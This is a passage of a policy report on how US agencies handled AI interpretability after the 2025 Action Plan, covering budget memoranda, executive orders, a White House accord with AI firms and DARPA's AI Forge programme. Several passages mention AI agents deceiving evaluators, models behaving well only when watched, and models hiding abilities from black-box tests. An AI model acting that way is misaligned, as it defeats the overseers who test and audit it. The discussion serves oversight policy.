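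Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, was more specific. It saw a gap in ensuring that the private systems people and businesses use are safe, secure and interpretable, and wanted independent organisations to check them. This criticism is harder to answer than the one about money, because even a generously funded DARPA programme would give a hospital no assurance about the model it had bought unless someone applied the resulting methods to that model and reported the results.

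The FAS policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposes funding research, setting up agreements between interpretability experts and government laboratories, and having agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI. The Action Plan's main proposal for procurement rules instead concerns ideological bias.

### What had happened by late 2026

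Ball told Statecraft that agencies act on provisions that have a deadline or, better still, must be ready for an event where the president will speak. He said someone at the White House also has to keep asking agencies about them. The interpretability section had no deadline, and Ball announced his departure on 11 August 2025, less than three weeks after the plan came out. The plan contained about a hundred recommendations, and he estimated that OSTP had 25 to 30 staff when he left.

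Some of the plan's recommendations received funding even though the plan had no budget. The White House also recommended investment in automated laboratories that scientists can operate remotely, without naming a sum. The NSF opened a competition worth up to $100 million for them, and by August 2026 the network had grown to $400 million, of which the NSF was providing $380 million. In January 2026, when House staff listed the money that had followed the plan, they cited the laboratories and a $152 million project, funded by the NSF and Nvidia, to build open models for science. They listed no money for interpretability. They also softened the plan's recommendation on interpretability, writing that DARPA, CAISI and the NSF should "prioritize" the subject, without mentioning a new programme.

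DARPA and the NSF announced the programme, a university research forum called AI Forge, on 1 June 2026, a little over ten months after the plan's release. The forum covers interpretability, control and adversarial robustness (Griffin, 2026, *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge*).

*America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), from the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, counted 103 recommendations in the plan and looked for public evidence of progress on each up to 27 August 2026. It judged 7 complete, 54 partly carried out and 9 in progress, and could not verify the other 33. It found that agencies had done best where they could satisfy a recommendation by issuing a document, and worse where they needed new funding or sustained cooperation with one another. Its discussion does not cover the interpretability recommendations.

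The hackathon fits the second half of that finding. It needed five federal bodies to cooperate and had no leader. There is no clear public sign that it has taken place, though the agencies might have run something similar under another name or made it part of an existing competition.

The Strategic Plan is more puzzling, since OSTP could satisfy that recommendation by publishing one. In January 2026, House staff mentioned only one step towards it, the April 2025 request for public comments. In August 2026, OSTP released a different document, the National Security Science and Technology Strategy. According to MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D*, the strategy lists AI and autonomy among the technologies agencies should prioritise, and leaves plans for particular technologies until later.

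A few days after its release, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, which could mean the Strategic Plan or one of the new strategy's follow-ups. OSTP may have published the Strategic Plan with little notice amid other White House science news that summer and autumn, which included more than $5 billion for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research. But that would be an odd way to release a document meant to guide all federal spending on AI research. Until a new plan appears, the 2023 version remains the latest, and the recommendation to prioritise interpretability cannot take effect.

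## White House budget memoranda, orders and agreements after the Action Plan

Agencies are still waiting for a new strategic plan for AI research, but every year the White House sends them a shorter memorandum on research budget priorities. The September 2025 memorandum included interpretability, but the July 2026 one left it out. Over the same period, the administration issued orders on AI in science and on cybersecurity, wrote rules for buying language models, and signed an agreement with six technology companies. These texts mostly concern using AI, securing it and checking the companies that build it.

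### What a priorities memorandum can do

The directors of the budget office (OMB) and the science office (OSTP) jointly sign the memorandum. They send it while agencies are preparing budget requests for a fiscal year that starts more than a year later. McKenzie (2025) explains in *AI and Quantum Among Top White House R&D Priorities for FY2027* that Congress sets the research budget and the memorandum only signals what the administration wants to fund.

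Suppose an official at the NSF wants $30 million for research on the internal computations of neural networks. She puts it in the agency's request and cites the memorandum to defend it. The budget office can keep, reduce or remove the item before the president's budget goes to Congress, and Congress can fund it or ignore it. The memorandum helps her inside the executive branch but has little force in Congress.

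### One phrase in the fiscal 2027 memorandum

The memorandum for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, is dated 23 September 2025, exactly two months after the Action Plan. In its paragraph on AI, Vought and Kratsios (2025), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, give four areas of emphasis for fundamental research:

- new AI architectures
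- techniques that perform well or need less data
- "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems"
- robustness against attack, resilience and security

The memorandum does not define these terms. Controllability usually means the ability to keep a system within limits or stop it, and steerability means how easily a developer or user can direct its behaviour. The last two areas closely match the Action Plan's interpretability, control and robustness, so the White House most likely reused the plan's language in its budget guidance.

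That made the phrase a little more useful than the passage in the plan, because agencies have to account for the memorandum when they ask for money. But interpretability shares one item on a list of four with two other subjects, and the same paragraph also covers AI for fusion energy, self-driving cars and space navigation. AI is one of six technologies under the first of five budget priorities. Vought and Kratsios attached no sum to interpretability and did not rank the areas of emphasis, so an agency could spend everything on new architectures and still say it had followed the guidance.

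It would also be hard to check whether agencies had funded interpretability research. The memorandum tells them to sort their research funding into basic research, applied research and experimental development when they report on performance. Those categories show how close the work is to a product, and an interpretability grant would be counted in the total for basic research. Agencies usually send their requests to the budget office in September, so officials had little time after the memorandum came out to build a new programme around its wording on interpretability.

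### What replaced it in fiscal 2028

The next memorandum came out on 21 July 2026. At fourteen pages, it is almost twice as long as its predecessor, but it contains neither "interpretability" nor "explainability". The closest word is "interpret", which appears in a passage about laboratories where AI systems generate hypotheses, run experiments and interpret the results.

That passage is typical of how Kratsios and Vought (2026) treat AI in *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*. They want agencies to fund AI as a tool for scientific discovery, and they set four funding priorities: research that uses AI in new ways, foundation models for particular sciences, datasets to train those models, and laboratory equipment that AI can operate. (A foundation model is a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks.) They also want agencies to treat the Genesis Mission, the administration's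 programme for AI in science, as "a central R&D priority".

In 2025 the White House asked for research on AI as well as research that uses it. By 2026 it had dropped most of its requests for research on AI, including those for interpretability, robustness against attack and better ways to evaluate AI systems.

### Why the phrase disappeared

The simplest explanation is that the administration no longer considered interpretability a priority, though the text supports this only for the annual list. A judgement against interpretability in particular is less likely, because Kratsios and Vought also dropped new architectures and data-efficient techniques, which are not AI safety topics.

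The one reason they give that might apply is that the Genesis Mission is designed to speed up science "rather than crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". A budget examiner could use this against an interpretability proposal, since several large AI companies already pay for such research. However, the sentence explains the design of one programme, without naming any crowded subfields or instructing agencies to leave them.

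It is also debatable whether interpretability is a crowded field. Companies can study their own models with full access to the weights, but they choose which questions to ask and what to publish. A university that independently checks a company's account of its model does work the company has little reason to fund. Kratsios and Vought want agencies to prioritise AI work "that industry is unlikely to pursue on its own", though that phrase comes from the passage on AI for science. Independent interpretability research seems to meet that criterion.

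Another possibility is that the White House thought AI Forge already covered interpretability, though this is a guess without some other record of the drafting. The timing fits, since DARPA and the NSF had announced AI Forge, their programme on interpretability, control and robustness, seven weeks earlier. But Kratsios and Vought never mention it, although they name several other programmes as models for how to fund science, including the NSF's X-Labs. A new programme also needs money in later years, so AI Forge would have been a reason to keep interpretability in the budget guidance.

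The memorandum's format also changed, and this explains more. The White House published it as an annex to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a report on the whole research system. The White House release *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* describes the memorandum as a set of directives to carry out the report's recommendations, one of which is to fund and scale up the Genesis Mission. The 2025 memorandum had a paragraph for each technology, one of which included interpretability. The new memorandum has no equivalent paragraph because it is organised around scientific disciplines, national missions and ways of awarding grants.

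The new format explains how the phrase came to be dropped, but not why nobody restored it elsewhere in the document. The physics list includes topological states of matter and gravitational physics, and the list for mathematics and computer science includes computational complexity, post-quantum cryptography and the foundations of data science. A few words on how neural networks compute would have fitted easily into the second list.

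The text shows only that the White House dropped interpretability from its annual guidance, without stating why, and that agencies remain free to fund it. The NSF official with her $30 million proposal can no longer quote a sentence on interpretability from the guidance, so she would need a different argument. She could present the work as foundational computer science, which the memorandum encourages agencies to give a larger share of funding. She could also propose to study the internals of a scientific model in the hope of learning some chemistry or biology from it, much as researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero. Or she could use the "gap maps" that agencies are supposed to develop, which compare their grants with the unsolved problems in a field to show what they have neglected.

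The budget office set no checkable requirements for interpretability in either year, though it did for other parts of this memorandum. Agencies with research budgets of $3 billion or more had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit plans for new grant mechanisms, talent programmes and studies of how well science funding works. Each plan had to specify actions, timelines and responsible offices. Agencies also have to state in their budget requests which programmes will shift their spending towards earlier-stage research.

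The military case for interpretability research may also have become less urgent. The Action Plan argued that opaque models are hard to use in defence. But in May 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to deploy their systems on classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The department evidently didn't wait for an interpretability breakthrough. The agreements don't refute the plan's argument, because a model in use can still be unpredictable, but they remove some of the pressure to act on it.

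### AI for science and rules for buying models

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 through Executive Order 14363. The order put the Department of Energy in charge of building the American Science and Security Platform, a shared system of computing power, models and scientific data, and gave the department 270 days to try to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem. The mission is meant to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

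If a scientist using the platform can make an alloy that a model proposed and test its strength, she can judge the alloy without knowing why the model proposed it, though she may still want to know. A mission judged by its discoveries therefore gives agencies a weaker reason to fund interpretability than the Action Plan did, because an army can't safely test every decision a model might make in a war. The mission's reason is stronger where experiments are slow or expensive, as in fusion, and where the explanation is itself the discovery.

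The budget office's memorandum M-26-04, issued in December 2025, concerns the language models that agencies buy. It carries out one of the three orders Trump signed on the day of the Action Plan, which requires those models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts, so vendors that want federal business have to follow them.

The July 2025 order also limited how far agencies should go to check a model's neutrality. It allowed vendors to meet its transparency requirement by disclosing material such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), specifications and test results. It directed the budget office to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. These limits protect trade secrets and keep the procedure manageable, but they steer agencies towards documents and black-box tests.

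An agency that followed this approach might ask a model a thousand politically sensitive questions and score the answers. This would detect a model that openly favours one party, but it would be less reliable against a model trained to answer neutrally in tests and lean one way when it drafts a benefits leaflet. The mortgage study *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* looked for this kind of gap.

### The order of 2 June 2026

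Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not contain "interpretability", "explainability" or any equivalent. Most of it is about defending computer networks, including against attackers who use AI.

The section on advanced models gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to set up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

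A test of hacking ability is a black-box test. Testers give the model a target and see whether it breaks in, without needing to know how it found the weakness. White-box methods would help if the model was hiding its ability, but the White House did not ask for them. The order also does not define "access," which could mean that government researchers can examine the weights or only that they can send the model queries. The provisions on confidentiality and intellectual property would apply either way.

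The voluntary framework might settle this question, but the administration finished it without publishing it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials met the 1 August deadline and that the White House would not comment on whether it would release the text. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) was still asking the president to publish it. The unpublished framework could in principle give government scientists more access to model internals than any public document does, but outsiders can't check whether it does, and other researchers can't build on whatever those scientists learn.

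The order's only instruction about grants was for the budget office to find out within 30 days whether existing programmes had money for applicants developing "advanced AI vulnerability detection". In context, this means using AI to find flaws in software, which is a different field from finding flaws in AI. The order also rules out using its section on advanced models to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so the government can't use that section to require a white-box examination before release.

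### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" at the White House. Trump has told the government to use "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general.

The Accord sets out four layers of controls, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. Each company should monitor "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats and for unintended hacking. An internal team should make sure this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently, and a committee of the board should receive the reports.

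None of the four layers, as Republic World quotes them, mentions interpretability. The closest term is alignment, which usually means how well a model's aims and behaviour match what its developers intended. Interpretability research could help a company monitor alignment, for example by finding internal activity that accompanies deception. The company could also search records of what its models did, or use a second model to read the first one's written reasoning. The Accord leaves the choice of method to the company. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist, complained that the Accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or say how to measure them, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*.

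The omission is more surprising given what came before the agreement. Nautilus reported that AI agents deceiving their human evaluators had helped set off the public alarm that preceded the meeting. The standard argument for white-box methods is that models may deceive evaluators in this way, and the voluntary commitments of July 2023 had at least mentioned interpretability research.

The 2023 promise was nearly impossible to check, however, and the Accord adds an outside auditor, which could matter more than the missing word. But the auditor has to assess whether a company's controls "are operating as intended", and an ineffective control could meet that standard. Suppose a company searches its agents' activity records every night for signs of hacking. If an auditor confirmed that the search runs on schedule and that staff investigate every alert, the company would pass, even if the search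 could never detect a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be watched. The Accord sets no detailed technical standards for what auditors must test, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, so an auditor may examine a model's internals but doesn't have to.

#### How binding it is

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". It has no legal force, carries no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance, according to the National Law Review.

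The Accord's wording is weak even for a voluntary text. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks compared the Accord with the agreements that committee negotiates, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord introduces its four layers with "we believe each company should", and the official objected that nobody can prove such a statement false. The companies used "will" only to promise to keep meeting to set standards and best practices. The official also found the Accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

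The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the most likely enforcer, as with the 2023 commitments. Aalok Mehta, who directs AI research at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, said in WBOI's *Takeaways from Trump's summit with AI leaders* (2026) that the FTC's power over deceptive practices was the main enforcement mechanism he knew of. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC is already investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. But the FTC would need a fairly definite promise to enforce, and "We believe each company should" is a poor basis for a case. A company that has promised nothing about interpretability also can't deceive anyone by neglecting it.

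The promises became more definite on 3 December 2026, when officials met the companies to discuss putting the Accord into practice. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for their internal controls by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. These dates are the easiest part of the arrangement to check, because a journalist can find out whether a company has hired an auditor.

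The minimum standards matter most for interpretability. Each company can keep choosing its own methods if the standards specify only what it must watch for. But requiring evidence that the monitoring would catch a deceptive model would give companies a practical reason to examine the model's internals, even if the standards don't mention interpretability.

A government task force may also propose standards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump created the group shortly after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it, and its other leaders include the FTC's chairman. It has 120 days to report to the president on subjects that include standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

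### The four questions

The table puts the four questions to each document, with interpretability research as the test for money.

| Document | Who must act | Money for interpretability | Check and penalty | What had followed by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2027 memorandum | Agencies preparing budgets | No sum | No reporting by subject, no penalty | The next memorandum dropped the phrase |
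| Fiscal 2028 memorandum | Agencies preparing budgets | No sum | Reports on grant practices and stage of research | Requests are in preparation or under review |
| Genesis Mission order | Mainly the Department of Energy | Its funding is for using AI in science | Deadlines for the platform | The White House made it a central research priority |
| M-26-04 | Agencies and, through contracts, vendors | It is a purchasing rule and funds no research | Contract terms on truthfulness and neutrality | Agencies had until March 2026 to adopt procedures |
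| Order of 2 June 2026 | Security agencies; developers may volunteer | None; it considers grants only for vulnerability detection | Deadlines for officials, none for developers | A finished but unpublished framework |
| Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | None promised | Possibly the FTC, for deception | Dates for teams, auditors and standards |

The phrase in the fiscal 2027 memorandum is an aspiration. It is the only entry in the table that could directly support a request for interpretability money, and Congress had not yet settled the budgets it was meant to influence. According to late 2026 headlines from the science policy news service that carries McKenzie's reporting, decisions on research spending were waiting for the outgoing Congress, ahead of a funding deadline of 11 December. Even after Congress decides, finding out how much of the money reached interpretability may require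 searching through individual grants.

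## AI Forge, the research programme that followed the Action Plan

AI Forge is a competition that offers American universities funding for one-year research projects on AI for national security, including interpretability. DARPA leads it with the NSF, in collaboration with CAISI. The programme carries out one of the three recommendations in the Action Plan's section on interpretability, which DARPA quotes in a footnote to the programme's first report. Agencies have not visibly carried out the other two. By late November 2026 the programme had published rules, a cap on project costs and two successive lists of research problems, but its public pages did not name any winning teams.

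### From a workshop to a Pitch Day

DARPA worked out the programme's subject matter at a workshop in January 2026. *AI Forge*, DARPA's report on the workshop, says the participants were eight unnamed leading American AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other government officials. They agreed on which problems mattered most. DARPA also drew on conversations with the people who wrote the Action Plan. Its account of the workshop mentions no university researchers, although universities would lead all the projects. The list of problems therefore probably reflects what the makers and military buyers of AI find difficult more than what interpretability researchers think they can solve.

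DARPA published the report on 1 June 2026. The same day, it released a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), which gave universities three weeks to describe their experience and rank interpretability, control and robustness by interest. Each university could send one response, authorised by a senior official such as the provost. DARPA also asked whether the university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of winning it, a sign that it wanted to move fast. The request offered no money and could not lead directly to a contract.

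Matthew Marge, the DARPA official who manages the programme, also wrote a letter to researchers. The post *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared his letter on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, and called the project a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military use.

DARPA received nearly 130 responses and took them as proof of urgent national demand. But a response of at most eight pages takes a university little effort, so the number is better evidence that universities were interested than that they could do the research. The rankings would be more informative because they would show how many universities put interpretability first, but DARPA's programme page does not give them.

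Riverside Research, a nonprofit, administers the competition, and a company called GovSignals runs its website. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* sets out the procedure:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum, and Riverside sends members the call for abstracts.
2. A team submits an abstract of up to five pages, with a letter of endorsement from the university's administration.
3. Riverside passes the abstracts to a Governing Council, which invites some of the teams to a Pitch Day.
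4. The teams present their projects, and the council chooses the winners.
5. Riverside negotiates a subcontract with each winner.
6. The winners work for twelve months and demonstrate their results to the council.

So Riverside handles the paperwork and the council makes the decisions. In the conference talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, Marge (2026) listed DARPA as the council's lead and the NSF as its co-lead. He also showed two advisory boards, a scientific one for the AI companies and one for national security.

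By late August, GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* described the first round as closed, so universities had less than three months after the request for information to join the forum, read the call and write an abstract.

### What "operational interpretability" means

In the June report, DARPA defines interpretability as the science of making AI systems' "behavior, decisions, and impacts" understandable to humans. This definition is broad enough to include explainability. It would cover a project on better refusal letters for loan applicants as well as one on the internal computations of the lender's model.

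DARPA then narrows the aim to what it calls operational interpretability, which is meant to go beyond "explanations in routine settings". It gives no one-line definition, but its description amounts to methods that military and intelligence staff can use on the job to understand a model's reasoning and uncertainty, foresee its failures and intervene. The methods should work on large systems and suit the person using them, and their explanations must be verifiable. The methods may examine a model's internals or treat it as a black box. DARPA wants researchers to measure them on benchmarks drawn from real missions.

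Under this standard, even an elegant explanation of how a network works has little value if nobody can act on it, which is a reasonable position for a defence agency. The standard also addresses a weakness in the Action Plan, which assumed that people who could explain a model could predict what it would do. DARPA makes prediction part of the test, so a method that explains past outputs well but predicts new ones badly would fail. However, the report does not include the benchmarks or a target, such as the share of failures a method should catch in advance. Until somebody writes them, a team can choose its own measure of success.

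### The five interpretability problems of June 2026

The report lists five research problems, which DARPA calls challenges, under interpretability. To compare the first four, suppose an army supply office uses an AI agent, a model that can act by itself, to order and route spare parts. The agent reads 400 messages over two days, then sends a set of helicopter rotor blades to the wrong base.

**Scaling causal interpretability.** DARPA wants methods that identify which internal mechanisms cause a decision. It argues that many current methods show only that a feature mattered, as the SHAP table did for the refused loan. The researcher who switched off a group of units and saw the refusal turn into an approval had causal evidence. With the supply agent, she might look for the internal activity that represents which base is short of parts, change it, and see whether the agent sends the blades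 somewhere else.

DARPA also wants to know how such a mechanism behaves under stress and how it shifts while the system is running. This is much harder than finding the mechanism once, because a group of units that controls the destination in one conversation may do something else in the next, and the model may have a second route to the same answer that takes over when the first is blocked. Researchers have shown that causal methods work in small demonstrations, but DARPA wants tools that an operator can rely on. As a secondary use, it suggests applying the tools to models trained on scientific data to extract ideas that people have not yet had.

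**Black-box analysis of long failures** means finding out what went wrong from the record of the model's interactions, without access to its internals. Removing each message in turn and rerunning the agent to see whether the blades still go to the wrong base takes 400 runs. If the error needed two messages in combination, there are 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs to try. Language models' outputs are also usually somewhat random, so each run needs repeating. DARPA therefore asks for better methods than the present ones, which suit short exchanges, along with continuous monitoring and records that nobody can change undetected. For accountability, an agency should be able to establish whether the fault lay with the model, the person who instructed it or the data it received.

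This is the most practical item on the list for an agency that has bought a closed model. It is very different from mechanistic interpretability because it is based on the assumption that no one will ever examine the model's internals.

DARPA wants to automate interpretability because experts cannot study every failure by hand. The systems should generate explanations from text, images, sound and other sensor data, and suit them to the reader. For example, a supply clerk needs to know which order to correct, while an engineer needs to know which component to fix.

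DARPA recognises the danger that automation will produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that people trust too much. It proposes continuous verification, but this requires a reference to check explanations against, and the reference may be incomplete. The letter to the loan applicant matched its SHAP table in every detail but left out the model's estimate of her age, because the table left it out too. An automated explainer could pass the same kind of check and be misleading in the same way.

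**Interpretability for agents.** DARPA describes this as a shift from asking why a model produced a particular word to asking why a system took a particular series of actions. An agent sets goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory, and a fault can begin at any of these points. The supply agent might have had the right goal and a sensible plan but saved an out-of-date address in its memory on the first day. Researchers would build tools to reconstruct the agent's state at each step and to turn a monitor's alarm into a testable hypothesis about what caused it. DARPA also suggests behavioural "fingerprints", patterns that would let an investigator recognise a common type of failure or trace it to a particular stage of training.

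**Evaluation of AI for scientific discovery.** The problem is how to judge an AI system's scientific work when the system knows more than the experts and the right answer may not be clear for years. DARPA proposes AI judges, tests of whether those judges are reliable, and better ways to collect expert opinions. The output would be a package of evidence that other scientists could follow and reproduce. This is valuable but not really interpretability, because a chemist can confirm that a proposed catalyst works without learning anything about how the model came up with it.

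Only the causal problem requires studying model internals, though teams could also use white-box methods on automation and agents. The report's other two subjects, control and adversarial robustness, have five problems each.

The programme could also fund some work on model internals under the heading of control, where DARPA mentions representation engineering and activation steering. These techniques change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and using them well requires some knowledge of what that activity represents. A count of the grants labelled interpretability will therefore miss some relevant research and include some that does not involve a neural network's internals.

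### What the companies bring

DARPA argues that companies neglect the programme's problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, and that universities lack the computing power to take them on. Marge made the same case in his talk, with a slide stating that the market would not solve the problem by itself. If someone used the July budget memorandum's remark about abundant private capital against interpretability, DARPA's answer would likewise be that the private money is going elsewhere.

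The answer is stronger for some of the problems than for others. No AI company has much reason to work out how a military investigator should assign blame after a two-day failure, but several already pay for causal interpretability research. Universities can add independence to that research, along with tools that DARPA expects them to share openly.

The companies' main contribution would be access. In the June report, DARPA promises university researchers frontier-scale computing power and models. Marge's diagram of the programme includes model credits, computing power and operational data among the project resources, and under the first-round rules, teams are asked to estimate the "compute or model credits" they need. Credits normally buy queries, in which a researcher sends text to a company's model and gets text back. This is enough for the black-box problem, but causal work requires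 reading and changing the model's internal activity, and there is no promise of that access for closed models in either the report or the rules.

Bau and colleagues had proposed a way to give outsiders that access, and a company could still agree to something similar for an AI Forge project. Otherwise, a team that wants to study internals will need a model with public weights. Marge lists two Chinese models, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5, among notable recent releases and remarks on how close they came to American systems. An American defence programme might therefore pay for research on Chinese models because the American ones are closed, much as Bau and colleagues had warned.

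In return, DARPA offers companies more credibility in national security, access to university talent and a chance to help shape the "verification infrastructure" for future AI systems. The last offer calls for some caution, because a company that helps design the tests will later sell products that have to pass them. The programme also depends on companies for its models, so it may hesitate to fund research that embarrasses them. The main protection against these risks is the Governing Council, which makes the final choice of projects.

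### The second list

DARPA had promised to revise the problems every six months, and it has done so. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the forum's home page as it stood in late November 2026, gives the headings for the second cycle. Interpretability has gone from five problems to two:

- "Predict Emerging Failure"
- "Establish Causal Accountability"

The question that introduces them is whether people can detect a developing failure early enough to act, and then work out what caused it and how to correct it. For the supply office, this would mean a warning on the first day the agent went wrong and a reliable explanation afterwards of why.

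The evaluation of scientific AI has moved to a new fourth subject, AI assurance, where it fits better. AI assurance also covers how to justify continued trust in a system for a particular mission when conditions change. The causal and black-box problems seem to have merged, since the new heading on accountability uses a word from each. Automated explanations and the tracing of agents no longer have their own headings under interpretability, though a team could pursue either to predict failures or find their causes.

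DARPA cut the number of interpretability problems from four to two, but it also shortened the whole list from fifteen problems to nine, so interpretability's share fell only from 27% to 22%. The interpretability counts exclude the problem on scientific AI. The number of problems on a topic also does not determine its funding, because the council could choose three projects on one problem and none on another.

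The change in emphasis may matter more. In June, DARPA wrote explicitly about internal mechanisms and included "causal interpretability" in the title of its first problem. Neither of the new headings refers to a model's internals. A team could try to predict failures by watching for odd patterns in an agent's actions, and investigate causes by replaying its messages. White-box researchers can still compete, but they will have to show that examining internals gives earlier warnings or more reliable diagnoses than observing behaviour. That comparison follows naturally from operational interpretability and would be useful, but it could favour methods that work within a year over basic research that might work better in five.

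### What a project is worth

DARPA's original plans were more generous than the rules of the first cycle, as the table shows.

| Term | Request for information, June 2026 | First-cycle rules |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $750,000 to $3 million or higher | At most $1.5 million, including labour and overhead |
| Length | Up to one year | Twelve months |
| Computing | No amount given | Teams estimate it separately; no fixed ceiling |
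| Entries | One response per university | One abstract per university, on one problem |
| Leaders | US citizens or permanent residents | The same; the lead gives at least 20% of their time |
| Results | Shared, preferably under an open licence | Apache 2.0 or, with approval, a similar open licence |

Treating computing separately helps interpretability research because experiments on large models can use a lot of computing time, and a team doesn't have to choose between that and a postdoctoral researcher. However, the cap also has to cover the university's overhead. At an illustrative overhead rate of 55% of direct costs, about $970,000 of a $1.5 million award would go to the research itself.

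Each university is limited to one abstract. A large university might have one group that studies model internals and another that works on cyberattacks, but only one of them can lead a bid. Riverside evaluates the first valid abstract from each institution and ignores the rest, so the administration that signs the endorsement letters in effect decides whether the university competes on interpretability. The other group can still join another university's team, because the rules don't limit that. The limit spreads chances widely across the forum's members, which include Auburn and Utah State as well as MIT and Berkeley. But interpretability expertise may be concentrated at only some of them, in which case the limit keeps out some strong proposals.

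National laboratories cannot take part in AI Forge. Foreign students and researchers can join with government approval, but they cannot lead. Foreign universities have to seek funding elsewhere, for instance from the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's grant fund. The open licences are the best feature for everyone outside the programme, since a hospital or a rival laboratory could use a diagnostic tool that DARPA paid for.

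#### How much money there is

DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year and has not published a number. If it made ten at the first-cycle cap of $1.5 million, they would cost $15 million, plus computing. If the council divided them evenly among that cycle's three subjects, interpretability would receive $5 million, or about three projects. By comparison, the first round of the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme gave out $10.9 million, also split between interpretability and other fields.

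A Department of War press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, gives a figure for AI Forge as a whole. The department and the NSF have signed a memorandum of understanding on joint research, and the release lists "AI Forge ($40 million)" among their first areas of interest. It does not specify whose money this is or how many years it covers. The department is more specific about automated laboratories, to which it is dedicating $200 million in its multi-year budget plan, beginning in fiscal year 2028.

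If all $40 million went to projects at the cap, it would fund 26 of them. Funding about six a year for four years would leave a little for computing and administration. Both calculations assume that the money is new and is for AI Forge alone, which the release does not establish.

The June report, the request for information and the forum's rules also do not identify the line in DARPA's budget that pays for the programme. The source of funding matters because the Action Plan provided no money. A dedicated line in an appropriation would mean that Congress had seen and accepted the programme. If DARPA is paying from a general research account, its director can reduce or end AI Forge without asking anyone.

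The department presented AI Forge as part of its response to *Science: A New Golden Age*. The programme therefore has support in the Pentagon, even though that report's budget annex omits interpretability.

### Awards and the four questions

In late August 2026, GovSignals showed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. Neither the home page from late November nor DARPA's programme page lists any winners, though there may be some. Riverside must negotiate a subcontract with each chosen university before it can make an award, and a university might announce its own success with little publicity.

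The schedule for the second cycle is equally hard to determine. In late November, GovSignals still had a notice on the forum's home page that it would publish the schedule on 23 October. The date may have slipped, or the schedule may have gone up on the members-only part of the site without anyone updating the public page.

DARPA and the NSF started AI Forge, as the Action Plan recommended. The programme places duties only on those who choose to join. No company has to contribute models, and no university has to apply. A university that wins signs a subcontract and has to demonstrate its work to the council after twelve months.

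AI Forge is the first funding commitment to follow from the Action Plan's passage on interpretability. It will award money through a competition with a known limit per project, though the total amount and its source remain unclear.

The subcontracts are also the only place where failure could have consequences. The council can judge whether a team delivered what it promised, and DARPA could presumably withhold money from a team that didn't. The agencies face no such check. No published rule reserves a share of the awards for interpretability, so the council could spend the entire first round on control and robustness without breaking the programme's rules.

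## The EU AI Act and the general-purpose AI Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It requires that people who use AI systems to help make sensitive decisions, such as whether to lend someone money, be able to interpret the systems' outputs. People affected by these systems can demand an explanation of some decisions. The Act also requires companies that make the most advanced general-purpose models to test them and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, gives these companies one way to meet their requirements.

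No article of the Act requires anyone to understand a model's internal computations, and the Code's safety chapter does not contain the word "interpretability". But both texts call for state-of-the-art evaluation methods, so a company could one day have to use interpretability tools even though neither text names them.

### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

The Act's rules on explanation mostly concern "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, public benefits and credit scoring. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the "provider" and the organisation that uses it is the "deployer". If a bank buys a model from a software company to score loan applicants, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

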